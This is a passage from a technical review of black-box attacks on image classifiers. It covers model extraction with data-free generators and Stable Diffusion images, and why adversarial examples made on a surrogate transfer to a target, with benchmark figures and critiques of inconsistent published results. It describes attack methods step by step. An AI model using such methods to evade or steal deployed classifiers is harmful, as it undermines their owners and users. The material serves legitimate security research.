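In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues divided the number of queries in each attack by the size of the target's training set. Data-free attacks needed on average more than 100 queries per training image, or over 5 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Most attacks that used real images made at most one query per training image.

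Few real services would allow so many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which outsiders could not query most deployed models, and some others allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Unlimited querying was the second most common answer, but a monitoring defence can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also doubt that data-free attacks would scale to high-resolution images, since nearly all the evidence comes from images of 32×32 pixels or smaller.

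Simple targets can require far fewer queries. Zhang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier on Azure, as Zhou and colleagues had, and BIM succeeded on every image after 9,200 queries. They describe this as 0.46% of DaST's query budget, which implies a budget of 2 million, but elsewhere in the paper they give it as 20 million.

### Why training fails with few queries

Early in training, the surrogate disagrees with the target on almost every image, so a generator that learns from this disagreement gets little help in finding informative ones. The surrogate in turn learns little from the resulting queries. With 256 images per batch, 5,000 queries allow only about 20 batches, too few for the two networks to improve together.

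In plots by Zhang and colleagues, DaST's generator and surrogate losses both swung sharply during training, and the surrogate's accuracy stayed around 10%. DFME was steadier, but its surrogate's loss stayed near zero while the generator's loss rose. The generator was producing images on which the surrogate already matched the target, so the surrogate learned almost nothing from further queries.

Another problem with large query budgets is that the surrogate partly forgets what it learned from earlier queries, because each update of the generator changes the query distribution. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured a surrogate accuracy of 51.4% at 7.4 million queries and 74.1% at 8.8 million. An attacker without real images cannot measure accuracy, so they cannot tell when to stop.

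Their method, MetaDFME, borrows from meta-learning, which trains a network to be a good starting point for later adjustments. In each round the attacker copies the generator and adjusts the copy with two gradient steps, so that it produces images on which the current surrogates disagree. The adjusted copy makes the queries. The original generator, with weights θ, then moves only part of the way towards the copy's weights θ̂:

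θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ).

So the original retains what useful images have in common across many rounds, while the copy adapts to the current surrogates. As in DisGUIDE, the surrogates keep training on stored queries and answers, which limits forgetting.

After 10 million label queries on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME's surrogate reached 85.2% accuracy and DisGUIDE's reached 81.8%, compared with 95.6% for the target. On CIFAR-100, the surrogates reached 56.4% and 50.2%. The gap on CIFAR-10 was wider in the second quarter of the query budget, when mean accuracy was 76.4% for MetaDFME and 61.2% for DisGUIDE, and MetaDFME's accuracy varied much less. In the original DisGUIDE experiments, the generator's output had the same numerical range as the target's data, a range that a real attacker would rarely know. Nguyen and colleagues ran both methods without this match.

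MetaDFME does not solve the problem of small query budgets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fluctuated more than DisGUIDE's in the first quarter of the queries, and even the smallest budget tested, for MNIST, was 1.2 million queries.

### Images from a public diffusion model

Much of a data-free attacker's budget goes on teaching a generator to produce usable images, and public image generators can already do that. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a text description into an image by removing noise step by step. The attack has four steps:

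1. The attacker asks for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, collects 200,000 images, and shrinks them to the target's input size.
2. The surrogate trains on these images, with the class name in the prompt as the label. This step involves no queries to the target.
3. The attacker picks some of the images, equally many per class, and queries the target once with each to get its label.
4. The surrogate trains further on those labels, and the attacker runs FGSM, BIM or PGD on it.

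The attacker has to know the names of the target's classes, which Knockoff Nets does not require.

On CIFAR-10, with a target at 93.9% accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy was as follows:

| Queries | Answers | Trained on diffusion images first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | yes | 80.6% |
| 5,000 | labels | yes | 81.5–81.8% |
| 5,000 | labels | no | 47.9% |
| 200,000 | labels | yes | 87.9% |
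| 5,000 | probabilities | yes | 88.8% |

The 5,000-label result differs slightly between two of the paper's tables, and a sentence in the text gives 87%, which matches neither table. Five GAN-based methods, including MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE, stayed between 10.5% and 12.6% with 5,000 label queries. Their generated images looked like noise.

Almost all of the surrogate's accuracy came from the diffusion images. The surrogate had 80.6% accuracy before its first query, and 5,000 labels added about one point. Even after 200,000 labels, about 91% of its accuracy above chance had been there from the start. The comparison with the GAN-based methods is therefore mostly between an attacker who starts with a good image generator and attackers who start without one. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DisGUIDE needed 10 million queries to reach 81.8%, roughly the accuracy that Shi and colleagues' surrogate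 had before any queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues warn of this hidden contribution from pre-trained generators and recommend counting the generators as part of the attacker's knowledge. They add that such generators will be more useful for some tasks than for others. Stable Diffusion was presumably trained on many images of cats and trucks, but an attacker copying a classifier of eye disease could expect less help from it.

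The target's answers mattered more in two other cases. With probability access, 5,000 queries gave 88.8%, a better result than 200,000 labels gave. On CIFAR-100, 150,000 labels raised the surrogate from 45.5% to 60.5%.

For the adversarial attacks, Shi and colleagues gave every method 150,000 queries. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, untargeted success on CIFAR-10 was:

| Method and access | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
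|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, labels | 33.2% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| Diffusion images, labels | 63.5% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Diffusion images, probabilities | 64.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |

The abstract reports a success rate of 98.68% and claims that the method needs only a hundredth of the usual queries. That rate is for the BIM attack with access to probabilities. The method as described uses labels, and with labels the same attack succeeded on 70.8% of images. The saving in queries comes from the accuracy experiments, since all methods had the same query budget in the attack experiments.

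In the probability results, for both the diffusion method and DFME, each of the six CIFAR-100 success rates is exactly 1.00 point higher than the corresponding CIFAR-10 rate. Separate measurements on two datasets would not normally differ by a constant, so at least one set of numbers is probably wrong.

The advantage over the best baseline, Zhang and colleagues' method, is also uncertain. That method scored 49.4% for PGD in this comparison, but in their own paper it reached 99.4% with 250,000 label queries, and 98.0% for BIM with 60,000, at the same perturbation budget and with the same types of network. If those results are right, the older method beats the diffusion-based one under label access, although its surrogate is much less accurate.

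Shi and colleagues also found that accuracy and attack success diverged in their own method. As the surrogate trained on diffusion images, its accuracy kept rising, but the success of attacks made using it rose only for the first five epochs and then gradually declined. They advise an attacker who cares mainly about adversarial examples to stop this training early.

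## How an attack on the surrogate carries over to the target

Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks can transfer well even from a surrogate that misclassifies many test images. Transfer depends on whether a change that moves an image across the surrogate's decision boundary also moves it across the target's.

### The linear case

Suppose that near an image x the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance r. The shortest way across is straight along the target's gradient. The attacker does not know that direction and instead takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, which makes an angle θ with it. Only the part ε·cos θ brings the image closer to the boundary, so the attack succeeds when

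ε·cos θ > r.

With r = 0.5 and ε = 1, the cosine has to exceed 0.5, so the angle must be under 60 degrees. The shortest step that works is r/cos θ, which grows quickly as the angle approaches 90 degrees:

| Angle | Cosine | Step needed when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 2.88 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 28.6 |

Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An attacker who picked a direction at random would need a step of about 28 to reach the boundary, which is half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Half the time, the step would lead away from the boundary.

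The distance r depends on how steep the target is, and in the linear case it equals the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. The cat photograph in the first section has a margin of 0.69, so a gradient of length 1.39 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5. If the gradient were ten times as long, the boundary would be at a distance of 0.05, and a step of length 1 would cross it at any angle under 87 degrees.

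Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same relation for the loss. To a first approximation, a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by

Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. A white-box attacker would get ε·‖∇ℓ‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box increase that survives the transfer. The approximation holds for small changes, and for larger ones if the classifier is smooth.

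The condition also shows why an attacker should go well past the surrogate's boundary. If both boundaries lie at distance r and the attack goes only just past the surrogate's, then ε is about r, and the image crosses the target's boundary only if the two gradients are almost parallel. DeepFool makes very small changes, which would explain why so few of Oliynyk and colleagues' DeepFool examples transferred. Demontis and colleagues use the whole perturbation budget for this reason.

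### Shared features

The linear case does not explain why separately trained networks should have similar gradients at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

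E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robust if a correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to each image,

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs might be useful without being robust. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, so two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same fragile ones. A small change that reverses those features then misleads both networks.

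To test whether fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to some class t, and then relabelled the image as t. To a person, the new labels look wrong. A network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly when t was chosen at random. When every image of a class got the same wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%, far above the 10% expected by chance. In this second version, relying on the visible content would have led the network to the wrong class on the test images, so it must have learned from the small changes.

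Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones to which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. Five architectures is a small sample, and similarity between architectures could explain both results. They also cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer and that a new network cannot learn a good classifier from. These examples support their account of transfer, but also mean that shared features do not explain every adversarial example.

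*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) later found that robust and non-robust features are related, and used the relation to make targeted examples that transfer well. According to *Defense That Attacks*, attacks made on networks with standard training transfer mainly to closely related networks, such as from the image network DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-201, because these networks rely on localised details. Attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer more widely because the features those networks rely on are more general.

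However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relation between how robust a defended model is and how well attacks made on it transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box attack, and the correlations between rank and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared defended models with ordinary ones rather than with each other.

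### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues checked their formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained linear models, kernel methods, small neural networks and random forests, using 5,900 images for the targets and a different 5,900 for the surrogates, without querying the targets. When the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients was higher, their perturbations were more similar and the surrogate attack came closer to the error rate of a white-box attack. However, an attacker cannot measure this cosine because it requires the target's gradient.

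*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides more direct evidence because it set the gradient alignment deliberately. It trained 16 pairs of LeNets, which are small convolutional networks for digits, eight pairs to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) used this as a defence by training a VGG-16 network to have misaligned gradients, and attacks made on other architectures fooled it less often.

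*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) seems to contradict this. It found that the gradients of large ImageNet models were almost orthogonal, with cosines close to 0, although untargeted examples transferred between the models. The size of the images may explain why they still transferred. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an l-infinity budget of 16/255 allows an l2 distance of up to 24.3. At that distance, a perturbation with a cosine of only 0.03 moves the image 0.73 towards the target's boundary, enough to cross it at r = 0.5. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.0026, less than a tenth as large, and would move the image by only 0.06.

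### Smooth surrogates

A surrogate's gradient can also be misleading because it changes erratically from one point to the next. Demontis and colleagues measure this by training the surrogate on different samples D of the same data and calculating the variance of its loss at a given point:

V(x, y) = E_D[ℓ(x, y)²] − (E_D[ℓ(x, y)])².

If the surrogate's variance V is high, the attack may end at a peak in the loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training sample, and the target is unlikely to have the same peak. For each type of classifier, the experiments compared a simple version, trained with a stronger penalty on complexity, with a more complex one. The simple surrogates had lower variance, and their attacks transferred significantly better for every type. Simple surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well. A simpler target, however, is harder to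 fool, because its gradient is shorter, which increases r.

These were small models with two classes. The evidence for large networks comes from the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, who ran more than 100 transfer attacks in the same setting. Many of these attacks smooth the surrogate's gradient during the attack without changing the surrogate. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks made using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The last column is the mean over the seven other undefended networks in the benchmark.

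| Attack | Method | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| BIM | ten small steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | BIM with momentum from earlier steps | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | also uses gradients at nearby images | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| MEF | looks for a region where the loss is high throughout | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| OPS | uses many random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% |

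BIM is twice as successful as FGSM on the surrogate but less successful on every other model, because its steps follow details that only the surrogate has. Attacks that average over neighbouring or transformed images are nearly as successful as BIM on the surrogate and transfer far better. They need many more gradient calculations, but no extra queries to the target.

### A bound from disagreement between models

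The explanations so far concern gradients. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, instead bound the attack's failure rate by the disagreement between models. Write T for the target, S for the surrogate and t for the class the attacker wants. Over a set of adversarial examples z,

P(T(z) ≠ t) ≤ P(S(z) ≠ t) + P(S(z) ≠ T(z)).

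If an adversarial example fails on the target, either it also failed on the surrogate or the two models disagree on it. So if 5% of the examples fail on the surrogate and the models disagree on 30%, at most 35% fail on the target.

The attacker cannot measure the disagreement with an unseen target. Zhao, Chu and colleagues therefore replace it with the largest disagreement between any two classifiers h and h′ in the set H of classifiers that do the task well:

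error on target ≤ error on surrogate + max over h, h′ in H of disagreement(h, h′) + Ω.

The bound holds with high probability, and Ω is a minor term from estimating the errors on a finite sample. The guarantee can easily be empty, because the right-hand side is at least 1 whenever some pair of accurate classifiers disagrees on every adversarial example. The disagreement also has to be measured on the adversarial examples, so high fidelity on ordinary test images does not make the bound small.

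The bound did lead to an effective attack, M3D, which trains two surrogates alongside a generator that alters images. The surrogates learn to disagree as much as possible on the altered images while staying accurate on the originals, and the generator learns to fool both and reduce their disagreement. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, M3D's mean targeted success rate on the seven networks was 61.9%, compared with 36.6% and 28.7% for the other two generator-based targeted attacks.

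### Why targeted attacks transfer worse

If the surrogate labels an altered image of a dog as a wolf and the target labels it as a fox, an untargeted attack has worked, but a targeted attack aimed at "wolf" has failed. In the linear picture, a targeted attack has to cross the boundary with one particular class, which is usually further away than the nearest boundary. The direction computed from the surrogate also has to lead towards that class in the target.

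*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* mapped the labels that several models assign to points on a plane through the original image. One axis of the plane was the gradient of one model, and the other was a random direction. At least 97.9% of the 1,000 labels did not appear in such a plane, so an attacker who followed that gradient could not have reached them. Further from the original image, the models assigned different labels to the same points, and even ResNets differed from one another.

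In the 2026 benchmark, OPS succeeded in 96.5% of untargeted attacks but only 23.7% of targeted ones. SU, which was designed for targeted attacks, reached 100% on its own surrogate and 5.4% on the other seven networks. L2T, which learns which combinations of image transformations to use, had a much smaller gap than OPS, with 85.5% untargeted success and 77.6% targeted, though it used 300 steps for the targeted attack and ten for the untargeted one. (The benchmark's text names Everywhere as the best attack of its group, but Everywhere's mean was 54.0%.) Against an adversarially trained network, L2T's targeted success was only 0.2%.

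### Unfair comparisons

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several attacks published as improvements do not beat older ones under equal conditions. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 31.5% and 37.7% on the seven networks, while the older VMI-FGSM averaged 54.6%. Some papers used weak baselines, comparing attacks that transform the input with attacks that only modify the gradient calculation. Others tested adversarial examples stored with more precision than an image file allows. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack takes and saving the images in an ordinary format before testing them.

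The reported figures for defended networks also need careful interpretation. Nearly every untargeted attack had a success rate between 38% and 51% against an adversarially trained classifier, including BIM, which hardly transfers to anything else. The classifier had probably misclassified many of those images before the attacks altered them.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by using only images that all the tested models classify correctly. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 and measured transfer to three networks with other architectures. The best attack, OPS, averaged 71.9% at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255, while plain PGD fell from 6.2% to 2.8%. They argue that the larger budget exaggerates transfer because it damages the image's content. That can't be the whole explanation, since PGD rarely succeeded even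 at 16/255. Still, most published transfer rates on ImageNet use 16/255, and an attacker whose changes must be less visible should expect much lower rates.

Targeted success rates in the same experiments were near zero for most attacks and 11.7% for OPS, even at 16/255. The listed setup for these attacks uses ten steps, compared with 300 in the benchmark, which may account for part of the difference.

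### How much the choice of surrogate matters

At 16/255, changing the surrogate made more difference than changing the attack. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer network, plain PGD averaged 78.5%. One of the four targets was a standard Swin-B. Without it, the average was 72.8%, still slightly above the average for OPS with a ResNet-50. OPS reached 95.5% with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, as the surrogate.

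Attacks transferred poorly between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though both have the same architecture. At 4/255, they succeeded on 0.4–2.2% of images in one direction and 1.4–6.4% in the other. Networks with identical layers can evidently learn quite different features if they are trained differently.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these factors more systematically. They trained 60 detectors to classify face images as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked each detector with 2,000 manipulated images at a budget of 8/255 and tested the resulting images on all the others. The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, a version of the Carlini-Wagner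 attack that averages over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise.

The table gives the increase in success, in percentage points, when surrogate and target share one property and the comparison holds the other measured properties fixed:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
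| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and data mattered most for CW-EOT. CW-EOT's averaging over transformations may remove architecture-specific details and leave features that come from the data, but Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or features. They trained each detector only once, so the effect of chance variation in training is unknown.

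None of the surrogates in these 2026 studies were trained on the target's answers. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers to queries can start with a common architecture and public pretrained weights, which may happen to match the target's. But a small query budget tends to widen the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's.

With a single surrogate, mean success against the deepfake detectors was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. When Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any example from a pool of surrogates fooled the target, mean success rose to 64.5%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. They describe this as an upper bound, because the attacker has to know which example works. The pool contains 60 to 80 candidates per image, depending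 on the target's training set, so finding a successful one could take that many queries.

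## Why a surrogate trained on few samples misplaces the boundary

Researchers usually judge surrogates by their accuracy or fidelity on test images. Neither is a good measure of where the decision boundary lies, and transfer depends on the boundary's position.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate's accuracy is its agreement with the true labels, and its fidelity is its agreement with the target. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict when the target makes mistakes. If the target classifies 90% of images correctly, an exact copy has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a flawless classifier has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity.

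On the same test images, however, the two figures cannot be far apart if the target is accurate. Suppose the target is right on a share a of the images and the surrogate on a share b. Both are right on at least a + b − 1 of them, and there they agree. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − b|. So

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, fidelity must be between 85% and 95%. In practice, fidelity is even closer to accuracy. The two differed by less than one percentage point for all the CIFAR-10 surrogates that Jagielski and colleagues trained on 250 to 4,000 queries, with or without MixMatch. Fidelity on test images therefore mostly measures how well the surrogate has learned the task.

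Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who wants adversarial examples should care about fidelity on slightly altered images rather than natural ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, recommends also measuring fidelity on points spread uniformly over the input space. But for an image classifier, such points look like static, so agreement on them does not measure how well the surrogate matches the boundary near photographs either.

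Two surrogates can agree with their targets about equally often on test images but differ greatly in how well their attacks transfer. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, compared ordinary targets with spiking networks, whose neurons exchange discrete pulses. The spiking targets encoded each input randomly, so they could return different labels for the same image. Starting from 100 seed images, Moshruba and Parsa ran four label-only attacks with up to 102,400 queries. In 10 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset, test agreement with the spiking target was higher than with the ordinary one or at most two points lower. But targeted adversarial examples transferred to the spiking targets 54% less often on average. Test agreement does not measure whether the surrogate has the right class on the far side of the boundary. Much of the difference in transfer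 came from noise in the labels. When the attacker queried each MNIST image five times and kept the most frequent label, targeted transfer rose to the level of the ordinary target.

### Training the same surrogate twice

Jagielski and colleagues also measured how much of a surrogate's behaviour comes from chance in its training. They used the target to label images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They then trained surrogates on these labels ten times and checked how often the surrogates gave the same label. In one version, every run used the same random initial weights and the same order of training images as the target, so the runs differed only through tiny variations in GPU arithmetic. In another, they fixed neither the initial weights nor the order.

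| Inputs | Same initial weights and order | Nothing fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| FGSM examples made on the target, budget 25/255 | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The surrogates agreed on most test images but disagreed on about a third of the adversarial ones. The attacker knew the exact training setup, so a shortage of data does not explain the disagreement. A small query budget would presumably increase the disagreement.

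If two surrogates disagree on an input, at least one of them differs from the target there. So if they agree on a share g of inputs, their average fidelity is at most (1 + g)/2. When no source of randomness in training is fixed, this bound is about 97% for test images, 84% for adversarial examples and 80% for random inputs. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set cannot exceed about 93.4% on test images. Agreement between surrogates does not by itself imply this stricter limit, since one surrogate, or a combination of several, could have higher fidelity than the average.

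Combining surrogates has not helped much in practice. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, combined six pretrained architectures to copy three CIFAR-10 targets from their labels. Fidelity rose from 93.7% with a single pretrained ResNet to 94.1% with the combination for the largest target, and from 85.2% to 87.0% for the smallest. In most of the combinations they tested, the networks made very similar predictions on test images, so averaging them changed little.

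Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, attribute such differences to the limited information in the answers. Queries constrain the surrogate on only part of the input space, and many different surrogates fit the same answers. They copied classifiers trained on US census data, then made 5,000 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few neurons. For a classifier that predicted whether people had moved home, each variant with few neurons switched off disagreed with the reference surrogate on almost nobody, but 40–100% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one variant. That range exaggerates how much two typical surrogates differ, because even rare disagreements add up to many people across 5,000 variants. For a classifier of income, the most divergent variant disagreed on 8–10% of people.

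### A toy model of sample size

A linear toy model shows how the number of samples affects the surrogate's gradient. Let the target be y = sign(w·x), where w is a vector of length one and x consists of d independent standard normal values. The attacker sees n labels and estimates the direction w by averaging label times input:

ŵ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Along w, each term contributes |w·x|, which has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80. In any direction perpendicular to w, the label carries no information about x, so the terms average out to zero with a leftover error of about 1/√n. There are d − 1 such directions, and their errors combine to a length of about √(d/n). The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is therefore about

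√(2/π) / √(2/π + d/n) = 1/√(1 + (π/2)·d/n).

For two linear classifiers at an angle θ, the share of these inputs on which they agree is 1 − θ/180°. The last column of the table uses the rule from the previous section that the step needed to cross the boundary grows as 1/cos θ. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image:

| Samples | Cosine | Angle | Agreement | Step needed, relative to the shortest |
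|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 82° | 55% | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 66° | 64% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 35° | 81% | 1.2 |
| 30,720 | 0.93 | 22° | 88% | 1.1 |

With 100 samples, the surrogate is barely better than chance, and the attacker has to change the image seven times as much as someone who knows the target. But an attack can succeed even when the surrogate is inaccurate. If the boundary is 0.5 away and the attacker may take an l2 step of 1.74, the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's boundary normals has to exceed 0.29. In the toy model, about 430 samples are enough for that, although the surrogate would agree with the target on only 59% of inputs. This fits the high success rates that Zhang and colleagues achieved with inaccurate surrogates.

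The toy problem is much easier when the target returns probabilities instead of labels. If the target returns p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), then ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each query gives one linear equation in w and b. The attacker can solve for both exactly after 3,073 independent queries. With only labels, the same number of queries gives a cosine of about 0.62.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, unlike independent Gaussian values, so images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A surrogate therefore needs fewer samples to agree with the target on natural images, and pretraining or diffusion-made training images reduce the number further. But the correlation can also leave the surrogate with the wrong gradient. In an extreme case, suppose images never vary in certain directions, and half the squared length of the target's weight vector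 lies in those directions, left over from its random initial weights. A surrogate can learn the other half perfectly while keeping its own random weights in the unused directions. It then agrees with the target on every natural image, yet the cosine between their gradients is only about 0.5. An attack that uses those directions will work less well on the target than on the surrogate, and training on more natural images won't correct the error. Something similar may explain why the Fashion-MNIST surrogates agreed with the target on test images but not on adversarial ones.

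### A hardness theorem for random networks

In the manuscript *What Should They Look Like?*, which shares two authors with GSBA, Moraffah, Xiao and Liu go further and argue that no realistic query budget is large enough to train a high-fidelity surrogate. They propose IGSA, an attack that still uses a discriminative surrogate but guides it with a generator trained to produce images near the boundary. They support this change with a theorem and a measurement.

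The theorem comes from Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*. It concerns networks whose weights are random numbers that nobody has trained. The inputs consist of n values of +1 or −1, every hidden layer has n neurons, and each neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. Das and colleagues follow two inputs through such a network. If the cosine between them is c before a layer, its expected value after the layer is

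(2/π)·arcsin(c).

Repeating this calculation from c = 0.90 gives 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09 over six successive layers. The representations of two similar inputs therefore soon become almost perpendicular, and a deep enough network gives the inputs practically unrelated labels. Any fixed function then has almost no correlation with a network picked at random, and the typical correlation shrinks exponentially with the depth h.

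The theorem applies to statistical-query learners. These are algorithms that never look at individual examples but only ask for averages, such as the mean of some function of input and label, and receive them with a small error. Such a learner needs a number of queries exponential in h to beat 50% accuracy by any fixed amount. With a number of queries only polynomial in h, its advantage over guessing is exponentially small. The result rules out efficient learning once the depth grows faster than log n. (A query here means a request for an average, not an image sent to the target.)

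Das and colleagues proved this for sign activations and only conjectured it for ReLU, the more common activation, which replaces negative values with zero. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extended the bound to a wider class of activations, still for random weights. Experiments by Das and colleagues support the general picture. They used random networks of 2 to 20 layers to label 10 million examples, then trained networks with the same architecture on them. The trained networks were nearly perfect at small depths but no better than chance at large ones.

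Shallower random networks are a different matter. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, proved that gradient descent can learn most random networks of constant depth in polynomial time, to any fixed accuracy. The two results are compatible, because one lets the depth grow with the input size and the other does not. (The polynomial's exponent grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks, so this is no practical attack either.)

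The theorem does not apply to trained image classifiers. It relies on similar inputs getting unrelated labels, whereas a trained classifier usually gives two similar photographs of a cat the same label. Pape and colleagues' single-network surrogates reached 85–96% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using only labels for half of each training set. Fidelity would have stayed close to chance if the theorem's conclusion held for trained classifiers. Jagielski and colleagues add that an attacker can avoid the theorem's limit by making assumptions that distinguish the target from a random network.

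The theorem also wouldn't favour a generator over a discriminative surrogate, since it limits either both or neither. In IGSA, the generator gets information about the target only through the surrogate, which is trained by gradient descent on the target's outputs. GSBA's generator depends on its auxiliary classifier in the same way. If the theorem applied to the target, that classifier would be close to chance, and its boundary would give the generator almost no information about the target's boundary.

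The restriction to statistical queries matters too. Gradient descent usually works with averages over batches, but it does not have to. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that stochastic gradient descent on a specially built network can learn anything learnable in polynomial time. An attacker can also choose individual queries and examine each answer. Jagielski and colleagues used this approach to recover the weights of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They moved an input along a line until the slope of the output changed abruptly, which happens where a neuron switches on or off. The difference between the slopes on the two sides gives that neuron's incoming weights, up to a sign, which they determined separately. The attack needs the target's logits in double precision.

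Later attacks of this type need only labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that work presented earlier that year extracted ReLU networks from labels in polynomial time, but finds that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Catching that neuron inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

Moraffah and colleagues define a high-fidelity surrogate as one that matches the target on every input. This can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero except in a tiny region of inputs, and finding this region takes about pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values a pixel can take and k grows with the network's width. With 256 values and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. But an attacker who only wants to alter photographs needs to find such a region only if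 it lies close to one of those photographs.

### A reported agreement of under 20%

Moraffah and colleagues also measured the accuracy of surrogates trained by DaST, ST-Data, DFTA (Zhang and colleagues' method) and IGSA, and how often they agreed with the target. The targets were a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. They report that the existing methods' surrogates had accuracies from 60% to over 90% but agreed with the target on less than 20% of samples. They attribute the low success rates of surrogate attacks to this low agreement.

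These figures cannot both describe ordinary test images. By the inequality above, a surrogate with 60% accuracy can agree with the target on under 20% of images only if the target's accuracy is below 60%. For a surrogate with 90% accuracy, the target's accuracy would have to be below 30%. A ResNet-20 normally classifies over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so even the 60% surrogate should agree with it on at least half of them.

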